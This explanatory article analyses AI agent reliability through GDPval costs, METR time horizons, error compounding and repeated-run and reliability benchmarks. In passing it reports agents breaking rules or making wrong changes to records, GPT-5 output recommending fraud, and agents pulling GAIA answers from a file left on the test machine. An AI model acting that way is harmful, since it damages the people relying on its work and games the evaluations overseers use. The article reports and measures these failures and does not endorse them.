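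Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who has the model retry until the result is good enough. The table gives the cost of the expert working alone divided by the cost of each approach, so a figure below 1 means using the model costs more.

| Model | Win rate | Running cost only | One try, with review | Repeated tries, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
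| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

On running cost alone, GPT-5 appears 474 times cheaper than an expert, but trying it once reduces the total cost by only about 15%. GPT-4o has the lowest running cost of the models but the highest total cost. Repeated tries raise that total further, because each one needs another $86 review.

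Under these formulas, trying a model once saves money if its win rate is above (*c* + *v*)/*H*, which is about 24% here. GPT-4o's win rate was well below this break-even point, and the other three models were above it. If a professional still has to review everything, even a perfect model can make the work only about 4.2 times cheaper, because the review alone costs $86.

The estimates may understate the models' usefulness. Patwardhan and colleagues note that a professional would probably improve the instructions after a failed attempt and get faster at reviewing. They also count no time for reviewing a human professional's work, which many companies would also review. But the estimates overstate the models' usefulness by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In terms of the delegation formula, they assume that the reviewer catches every error and that the worst outcome is having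 to do the job again.

### How bad were the failures?

Patwardhan and colleagues assessed severity separately by asking other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks where it had lost to the human professional. The experts rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. They rated another 26% or so as bad and unfit for use. In about 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original grader and thought the model's work was better. In the remaining cases, nearly half, the work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's.

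Most of GPT-5's "failures" would therefore cost little. An employer might gladly accept a slightly weaker slide deck for 76 cents. The formula includes the full cost of redoing the job for every failure, so it overstates the cost of ordinary failures and leaves out the cost of the worst ones.

Catastrophic errors could still outweigh everything else. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 1.8% of its work was catastrophic. Trying the model saved about $54 per task. At that rate, if reviewers missed one in five catastrophic results, an average loss of about $15,000 per miss would cancel the saving. That would be a large loss for a badly designed slide deck but not for a wrong diagnosis. A fair comparison would also subtract the catastrophic mistakes that human professionals make, but the severity ratings covered only the model's work.

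GDPval also tests finished documents, which a person can read before anything happens. An agent that changes a live database may do damage before anyone reviews its work. The 3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents cause disasters at work. It also comes from a 2025 model, and newer models may fail differently.

### How much have the scores improved?

Scores on GDPval rose quickly after the first results. According to Fortune (2025), GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human experts 70.9% of the time in December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count both wins and ties. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks benchmarks, notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone, and that the two measures should not be mixed.

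Estimates of savings can reasonably count ties as acceptable, since few people would redo work that is as good as an expert's. If 84.9% of a model's work is acceptable and a review still costs $86, the expected cost of a task is about $141 plus the cost of running the model. That makes the work roughly 2.5 times cheaper than an expert working alone, compared with 1.18 times for GPT-5. Checking becomes the largest expense, at about 60% of the total. The higher success rate alone produced most of the saving, which is a strong result for capability. But raising that rate further can save at most another $55 per task, so cheaper checking could now save more.

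OpenAI has since stopped publishing the number needed for this calculation. Its July launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), instead lists a score on a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The launch materials for GPT-6 Astra do not mention GDPval at all, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out.

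Artificial Analysis ranks models by Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. On its leaderboard in late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These differences are well within the margin of error. Elo ratings are useful for choosing between models, and they have no maximum score. But they reflect only how often people or automated judges prefer one model's work to another's. Even the top model's work could be unusable, so a company cannot tell from its rating how much an expert would have to redo.

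### When should an agent decline a task?

So far, the agent has attempted every task it received. It could instead abstain when it is likely to fail, either by declining the task or by handing it to a person. A task is worth attempting only if the agent's chance of success is above the break-even success rate.

Suppose the 95% agent receives 1,000 tasks and would fail on 50 of them. It declines 100 that look doubtful, including 30 of the 50 it would have failed. It attempts the other 900, succeeds on 880 and fails on 20.

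| | Attempts all 1,000 | Declines 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 950 | 880 |
| Failures | 50 | 20 |
| Total value if a missed error costs $5,000 | $32,000 | $57,300 |
| Total value if a missed error costs $50 | $81,500 | $77,100 |

When a missed error costs $5,000, declining the doubtful tasks adds $25,300, even though the agent completes 70 fewer tasks. When a missed error costs $50, declining them loses $4,400. The agent would have succeeded on 70% of the tasks it declined, which is below the 92% needed to break even in the first case but above the 41% needed in the second. The dollar totals exclude anything a person might earn by doing the declined tasks.

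A test that scores a declined task as a failure would show the agent's success rate falling from 95% to 88%. In the $5,000 case, the agent would look worse on a leaderboard after a change that nearly doubled its value. Developers who train agents to do well on such tests have a reason to make the agents guess rather than decline.

Counting only the tasks an agent attempts creates the opposite problem. The cautious agent's success rate would be 97.8%, but an agent that attempted one very easy task and declined the other 999 would score 100%. METR therefore says that evaluators should consider correctness together with coverage, the share of tasks attempted. The delegation formula accounts for both, since an agent that declines everything earns nothing.

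Abstention helps only if the agent can tell which tasks it is likely to fail. If it declined 100 tasks at random, its success rate would stay at 95% and the total value in the $5,000 case would fall to $28,800. Recognizing likely failures is itself an ability, but an ordinary pass rate doesn't measure it.

An agent can also ask a question instead of declining the whole task. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user does not reply, the model makes reasonable assumptions where appropriate but waits before decisions with major consequences. GDPval cannot reward this behavior, because it gives a model all its instructions at once and allows no conversation. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context, which it could have asked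 for in a real job.

Questions take up people's time, so an agent can ask too many. If a question costs $5 to answer, asking it is worthwhile in the $5,000 example when it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.4 percentage points. In the $50 example, it would have to raise the chance by more than 3.3 points.

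## How do small error rates add up in long tasks and linked work?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete only about 74% of 30-step tasks, if the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing a task is the success rate per step, *s*, raised to the power of the number of steps, *n*:

chance of completing the task = *s*^*n*

The same agent would complete about 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 30-step tasks 99% of the time, it could fail on only about one step in 3,000.

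Real agents depart from this formula partly because they can correct their mistakes. A coding agent may run its program, see an error message and fix the bug. If the 99% agent fixed half of its mistakes before they did any harm, its effective error rate would be 0.5% per step, and it would complete 86% of 30-step tasks. If it fixed nine in ten, it would complete 97%.

Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. An agent that misreads the currency on an invoice may then enter the wrong amount and send the supplier a wrong confirmation. This can make the task success rate higher than the formula predicts. At a 1% error rate per step, 1,000 tasks of 30 steps contain about 300 errors. If errors always come in threes, they affect only 100 tasks, so the agent completes 90% of its tasks instead of 74%. But each failed task contains three mistakes to find and repair, so the average failure probably costs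 more.

### How METR estimates time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so researchers rarely know an agent's error rate per step. They can measure how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, which is what METR does to estimate time horizons. For each agent, METR fits the curve

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls with length. If *β* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate, *p*:

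horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only a little over an hour. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

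An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure would therefore often produce the same failure.

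The estimates are also quite uncertain. METR has only about 230 tasks, and its margin of error is often a factor of two in each direction. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. As an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the agent strictly better, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The original curve had to be shallow to account for occasional failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve also predicts more success on very long ones.

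Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more dependable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertainty about the time people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Naam calculates that, for research work inside companies, 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those based on OpenAI's own figures and 41 times longer than those based on Google's.

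Companies that want to let agents work alone would often prefer to know the 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one. Estimating it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Even for a single kind of task, an agent would have to pass about 300 independent runs without a failure before testers could be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%. Broken tasks would also distort the results more. If the automatic scoring were wrong on 1% of tasks, a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 99% of the time. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it publishes, but their current length cannot be worked out from their growth rate alone.

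### Does an agent's risk of failure stay constant?

One way to estimate a 99% horizon is to make an assumption about the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate is roughly constant. An agent's 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

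success rate = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work when both days must go well.

With a constant hazard rate, an agent's 80% horizon (the length of task it completes 80% of the time) is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. The 80% prediction was fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data. Its horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are made up of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

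Human results fit the theory less well. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours. The actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord noted another possible explanation, which is that the human data combined people of different abilities, and the better ones would account for a growing share of the successes as tasks got longer.

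Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton reanalyzed METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, the formula becomes

success rate = 0.5^((*t* / *h*)^*k*)

The extra number, *k*, is called the shape. The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, and most were near 0.6. The estimate for humans was 0.37. At a shape of 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of the rate at one hour, compared with about 23% at a shape of 0.37.

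METR's data record only whether an agent passed or failed each task, not when it went wrong, so they don't show that agents become more dependable as they work. The fall in the hazard rate comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, and it could appear even if the rate stayed constant within each task, because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a 0.1% chance of failure per step and the other half have a 4% chance. An agent would complete about 63% of 30-step tasks. If all tasks had the same hazard rate, that result would predict 40% for 60-step tasks, but the agent would complete 51%, nearly all of them from the safer half.

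Nguyen and Fithian's statistical analysis of METR's time horizons provides some evidence that tasks of the same length do differ in this way. When an agent attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

### How long is a 99% horizon?

The curves give similar results near the 50% horizon but very different ones at 99%. The table shows each curve's implications for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. METR's curve appears twice because the results depend on how steep it is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the ratio was closer to an eleventh.

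| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success rate on 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds | 35% |
| METR's curve, ratio of one-fifth | 3 hours 12 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 36% |
| METR's curve, ratio of one-eleventh | 1 hour 27 minutes | 20 seconds | 40% |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two days might be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute, or it might be that reliable on tasks of nearly 15 minutes.

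Ord reports that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, but that ratio does not hold in general. In the table, the Weibull's 99% horizon is shorter than that of METR's steeper curve but longer than that of its shallower curve. Hamilton found that METR's type of curve fits the existing data slightly better, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, which seems right.

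None of these curves is reliable so far from the data. For a person with a 16-hour horizon and a shape parameter of 0.37, the Weibull curve would predict a 99% horizon of less than one second, which is hard to believe of a skilled professional. Occasional failures on easy tasks, whatever their cause, can greatly change the predicted curve.

Even METR's 80% horizons are disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. It estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 48 seconds for a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's 15 minutes. In the comments, METR researchers replied that their method already reflects much of this variation, and the post's author withdrew the claim that METR measures only tasks of typical difficulty. A statistician who works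 with METR had built a similar model, which gave recent AI systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

The curves also imply different timelines for reliable agents. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape, then under a constant hazard rate the 99% horizon will reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does, and each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) will take another year. Under the Weibull with shape 0.6, the first lag is about three years, and each additional nine takes another 20 months. Hamilton's results offer some support for assuming a fixed shape, since the shape parameter *k* changed little as models improved.

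### Should the standard be human reliability?

A fixed reliability standard such as 80% or 99% may be too strict for tasks that people also often fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with people instead. It finds the task length at which METR's reliability curves for an agent and for the human participants cross. Below that length, the agent is more reliable than the people were.

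GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the human participants. But its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer, so people were more reliable on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. The task length at which models and people were equally reliable doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The results became very strange for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a crossing point of 440 minutes, but Opus 4.5's was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The reason is in the formula:

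log of crossing length = difference in intercepts / difference in slopes

The intercept reflects how well the agent or the people do on very short tasks, and the slope reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, which is close to zero because they were −0.40 for Opus 4.5 and −0.38 for people. The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally. The result does suggest that Opus 4.5 was at least as reliable as METR's human participants on tasks of every length in the test.

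The human participants' performance might be a low standard, because METR has said that they had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Their curve puts their success rate at 22% for 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would have succeeded at 50% of those tasks, Opus 4.5's crossing point falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. That is slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes, so this assumption also reverses the order of the two models.

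Comparing agents with people is a sensible way to decide whether to replace a person with an agent, but it needs good data on people who do the work for a living. It also leaves out how much damage the failures do. An agent could fail as often as a person and do far more harm, for example by carrying on after a mistake that would have made the person stop and ask for help.

### What if a product is only as good as its worst part?

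Errors also multiply when many people or machines contribute to one product. Michael Kremer (1993) built an economic model on this idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's model, each worker performs one task, and the quality of that work, *q*, is the share of the product's potential value that survives it. The value of the product is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

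value ∝ *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

A product made by ten workers of quality 0.99 keeps about 90% of its potential value, but only 35% if their quality is 0.9. A company can't make up for this by hiring more mediocre workers, because each weak step reduces the value of everyone else's work.

Good workers are therefore most valuable alongside other good workers. Suppose two workers have a quality of 0.9 and two of 0.5, and each product needs a pair. Pairing workers of equal quality produces a total value of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, but mixed pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Kremer used this to help explain why small differences in skill could accompany large differences in wages and national income.

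The same reasoning applies to an agent that handles one step of a ten-step process. Raising its quality from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 8.2% of the potential value if the other nine steps have a quality of 0.99, but only 3.5% if they have a quality of 0.9. A careful company therefore gains more from a reliable agent, and loses more from an unreliable one, than a careless company does.

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb extend the model to automation. They point out that when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the others well. Suppose a lawyer has ten hours for two tasks. Five hours on a task gives a quality of 0.8, and ten hours gives 0.95. If the lawyer does both tasks, the result is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its potential. If an agent does one task at a quality of only 0.7, the lawyer can spend all ten hours on the other, and the result is worth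 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The agent is worth using even though it does its task worse than the lawyer would in five hours.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a company cannot decide which tasks to automate by comparing people and machines one task at a time. Automating several tasks together may be profitable even when automating any one alone would not be. Workers can also earn more under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become the bottleneck and doing them well is worth more. For the same reason, they argue, predictions of job losses that add up the tasks AI could do will tend to be too high. These conclusions are theoretical and depend on how closely a job resembles a chain of tasks whose qualities multiply. If the agent's mistakes could expose the lawyer's client to a huge claim, the extra 2.5% of value would not justify using it.

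### When can a company check only the end of a chain?

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues examine how companies divide such chains between people and AI. In their model, a person can do a step, use AI for it and check the result, or let AI do several consecutive steps and check only the last one. Checking only the last step saves a lot of human time, but every step in the chain has to go well.

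A small improvement in quality can then change how a company organizes its work. Suppose, for example, that a process has 30 steps, an agent costs almost nothing to run, and each check costs $10. If a person checks every step and the agent repeats any that fail, the expected cost is $300 / *s*, where *s* is the success rate per step. If the person checks only the final result and the agent repeats the whole chain after a failure, the expected cost is $10 / *s*^30.

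| Success rate per step | Check every step | Check only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $353 | $1,310 |
| 92% | $326 | $122 |
| 95% | $316 | $47 |

The company should check every step when the agent's success rate is 85%. If the rate rises to 92%, the company should check only at the end, and its costs fall to about a third. Checking only at the end becomes the better choice at about 89%. A company that kept checking every step would save only $27 from the same improvement, so it could easily conclude that the better agent made little difference.

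Checking only the final result is often harder than the example suggests, because a person may need much longer to check the result of 30 steps than the result of one. If the final check costs $60, the company should keep checking every step until the success rate reaches about 95%. The example also assumes that the final check catches every error and that failed attempts do no harm. If one of the steps sends money to a supplier, a check at the end can't prevent a wrong payment.

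When steps are linked, it can also make sense to use AI for a step that a person does better. If the steps before and after it are suited to AI, a person brought in for the middle step has to check the earlier work, do the step and hand the result back. A slightly worse result from AI may be preferable to the extra checking and handoff.

Consistent with their theory, Demirer and colleagues find that the steps AI performs tend to occur next to each other, and that a step is more likely to go to AI if AI also performs its neighbors. Jobs have less automation when the steps suited to AI are scattered than when they are close together. These findings support looking at how steps are connected as well as how many of them AI can do. But neighboring steps often involve similar work, which could explain some of the clustering. The patterns also don't show that a small rise in quality has caused companies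 to reorganize.

### How much is another nine worth?

Because errors multiply, it is often more useful to look at how far the failure rate has fallen than at how far the success rate has risen. Counting nines does this:

nines = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

By this formula, a success rate of 98% is about 1.7 nines. If the steps in a chain are independent, the chain's failure rate is roughly the number of steps times the failure rate of each step, as long as the result is small. A chain of ten steps therefore has about one nine fewer than each step, and a chain of 1,000 steps has about three fewer.

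| Success rate per step | Nines | 30 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 2 | 74% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 97% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 99.7% | 90% |

The value of another nine of per-step reliability depends on the length of the chain. For 30 steps, the second nine (going from 90% to 99%) helps most, raising the completion rate by 70 percentage points, while the fourth (from 99.9% to 99.99%) adds less than three. For 1,000 steps, the second nine adds almost nothing, and the fourth adds more than 50 points. A new model may therefore seem little better to someone who uses an agent for short tasks, even if it can complete very long tasks that the previous model usually failed.

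The choice of scale can also determine which of two companies seems to be progressing faster. Suppose one company's agent improves from a 50% success rate to 80% while a rival's improves from 98% to 99.5%. Measured in percentage points, the first company is catching up, since the gap has shrunk from 48 points to 19.5. Measured in nines, it is falling further behind, since it gained 0.4 while its rival gained 0.6. Its agent used to fail 25 times as often as the rival's and now fails 40 times as often.

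Both descriptions are accurate, and which one is more useful depends on the work. Percentage points are a good guide for separate tasks where failures do little harm, because each additional success is worth about the same. On 1,000 such tasks, the first company's improvement produces 300 more successes and its rival's produces 15. Nines are a better guide for long chains of steps. If the success rates apply to each step of a 30-step task, the first company's agent still completes only about 0.1% of tasks after improving, while its rival's completion rate rises from 55% to 86%.

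Like pass rates, nines of reliability count every failure equally. If formatting mistakes that cost $10 each made up nine-tenths of an agent's failures, an engineer could add a nine by removing only those mistakes, and the agent's most expensive failure would remain just as likely.

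## How often do AI agents go wrong, and how badly?

In tests of customer service and office work, the best AI agents of 2026 fail roughly a fifth to a third of tasks. They break a rule or leave a wrong change in a company's records much less often, in about 1% to 6% of attempts. Error rates for real work are harder to find because companies seldom know how many mistakes their agents make.

### Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

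A company that has an agent process refunds needs it to get the same kind of request right every day. Testers can check this by running each task several times. Two statistics with confusingly similar names summarize the results. The first, pass@*k*, is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* runs succeeds. The second, pass^*k*, is the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents that deal with customers, gives a formula for the second. If an agent succeeds in *c* out of *n* runs of a task, then for that task

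pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks. For example, four runs of a task contain six possible pairs. If three of the runs succeed, both runs succeed in three of the six pairs, so pass^2 is 50%, compared with an average success rate of 75%.

Pass^20, the chance that an agent succeeds on all 20 attempts at a task, can distinguish agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. The first always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^20 is 70%. The second has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at every task, so its pass^20 is less than 0.1%.

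Real agents fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 507 simulated business requests 20 times each. Typical requests were to refund part of an order, update an insurance claim or give an employee access to an application. Automatic checks inspected the company's records and failed any attempt that missed a required change or made a wrong or extra one.

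Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts on average, and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks. The open model Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 17.6% of tasks. Opus 5 therefore led by 9 percentage points in average success rate and by 30 points in the share of tasks it solved every time. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks and every time on 10.9%.

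Opus 5 never failed on 241 of the tasks and succeeded about 36% of the time on the other 266. A company that could tell the two groups apart in advance could let the agent do the first group unsupervised and give the second to people. The company should still be careful with the first group, because 20 successes in a row on a task show only, with 95% confidence, that the agent's success rate on that task is above about 86%.

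Other repeated tests have similar results. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores were a third to a half as high when all three runs had to succeed as when one success was enough. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Nearly a quarter of the variation in its recorded scores came from which run the benchmark happened to save. When the researchers repeated the runs, tasks recorded as successes tended to score lower and tasks recorded as failures tended to score higher, as one would expect when luck plays a part.

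Some failures do recur every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, includes a class of tasks where 11 of 13 agents did not get every decision right in all three attempts on any task. The best agent did so on 11% of them. Recurring failures are easier to deal with than random ones, which may not appear until the agent is in use. Testers will probably find recurring failures in the first few runs, and a company can then keep the agent away from that kind of work.

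### The four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure both how agents cope with badly worded requests and how much harm they do when they fail, which repeated runs under the same conditions do not show. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require agents to browse the web, read files and combine what they find. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

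The researchers ran every task five times under ordinary conditions. They also reworded the instructions, adding the typos and abbreviations that real customers use, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

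The results go into four scores, each between 0 and 1.

**Consistency** is partly about whether an agent gets the same result each time. If *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed,

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because the measure is meant to be separate from capability. The full consistency score also reflects whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of money and computing power each time.

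**Robustness** is the agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent that usually succeeds on 80% of tasks but on only 60% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.75 for robustness to rewording.

**Predictability** uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If *c* is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

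predictability = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

**Safety** is the score closest to error cost:

safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three and leaves out safety.

### Has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability rose only a little across 24 months of model releases, while success rates rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. As of late November 2026, the newest model on the tracker was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, so the results do not cover GPT-6 Astra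 or other recent models.

The small overall gain combines very different trends. Consistency hardly improved, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order.

Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats from the start, but they had more trouble with reworded instructions. The test of broken tools was fairly gentle, though. The researchers' software made 20% of tool calls fail, then retried them up to three times, with a higher chance of success each time. Under its published settings, only about 2% of calls would have failed for good.

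Agents' predictability has improved on some measures but not others. Newer models, especially Claude models, are better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But a well-calibrated agent's confidence may not indicate which tasks it will fail. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one, its confidence doesn't help anyone decide what to check. On GAIA, agents did not get noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest models got worse. Agents did improve on τ-bench, where most models had been close to chance. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.2 had been more confident about the success 57% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5.

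Safety improved the most. The table compares the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability on Princeton University's tracker, averaged over both benchmarks.

| | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Tasks with a violation | 33% | 2% |

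More than three-quarters of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score but had almost no room to improve. The fall in violations, the largest proportional change, does not count toward the score. Reliability has improved only slightly on the average that Rabanser and colleagues chose, but this does not show that agents' errors have become only slightly less harmful.

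How far reliability lags behind capability also depends on the scale. The most reliable agent's success rate is more than four times the least reliable agent's, while its reliability score is only a quarter higher. Measured by distance from a perfect score, reliability still lags, but by much less: the most reliable agent's failure rate is about 70% lower than the least reliable agent's, and its shortfall in reliability is about 58% lower.

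### How far can these scores be trusted?

Any overall score depends on which measures it includes and how they are weighted. A reviewer of an earlier version on PREreview, a site for reviews of unpublished papers, objected to weighting the measures equally. A bank should care much more about broken rules than about whether an agent's running costs vary, while a research assistant's employer might have the opposite priorities. The reviewer also asked whether some of the measures overlap. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the choice of measures is partly subjective. They chose the measures before running the experiments so that the results could not influence the choice, and they encourage companies to set their own weights.

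They also designed the measures so that higher success rates would not automatically raise the reliability score, but this worked only partly. An agent that knows its overall success rate, *p*, and reports it as its confidence on every task gets a predictability score of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.76 for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and 0.84 for one that succeeds 80% of the time, though neither can tell which tasks it will fail. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a success rate of 60.3% and a predictability of 0.695, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.844. About half of that improvement in predictability would be expected from the higher success rate alone. Since this means that some of the measured gain in reliability was really a gain in capability, it does not weaken the case that reliability lags behind capability.

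The two benchmarks are a more serious limitation. Neither involves medicine, law or finance beyond airline refunds, and 26 tasks is very few. Besides the errors in τ-bench, the team found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. They closed these loopholes before publishing the final results. They also corrected a mistake in their formula for outcome consistency, which had given a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result. The range they originally reported, 30% to 75%, is therefore out of date, and the tracker's corrected averages run from 55% to 87%.

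The results may also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools, since Rabanser and colleagues used only one such program for each benchmark. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard of agents' capabilities, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on one benchmark when the team switched to different software. Switching software could also affect reliability.

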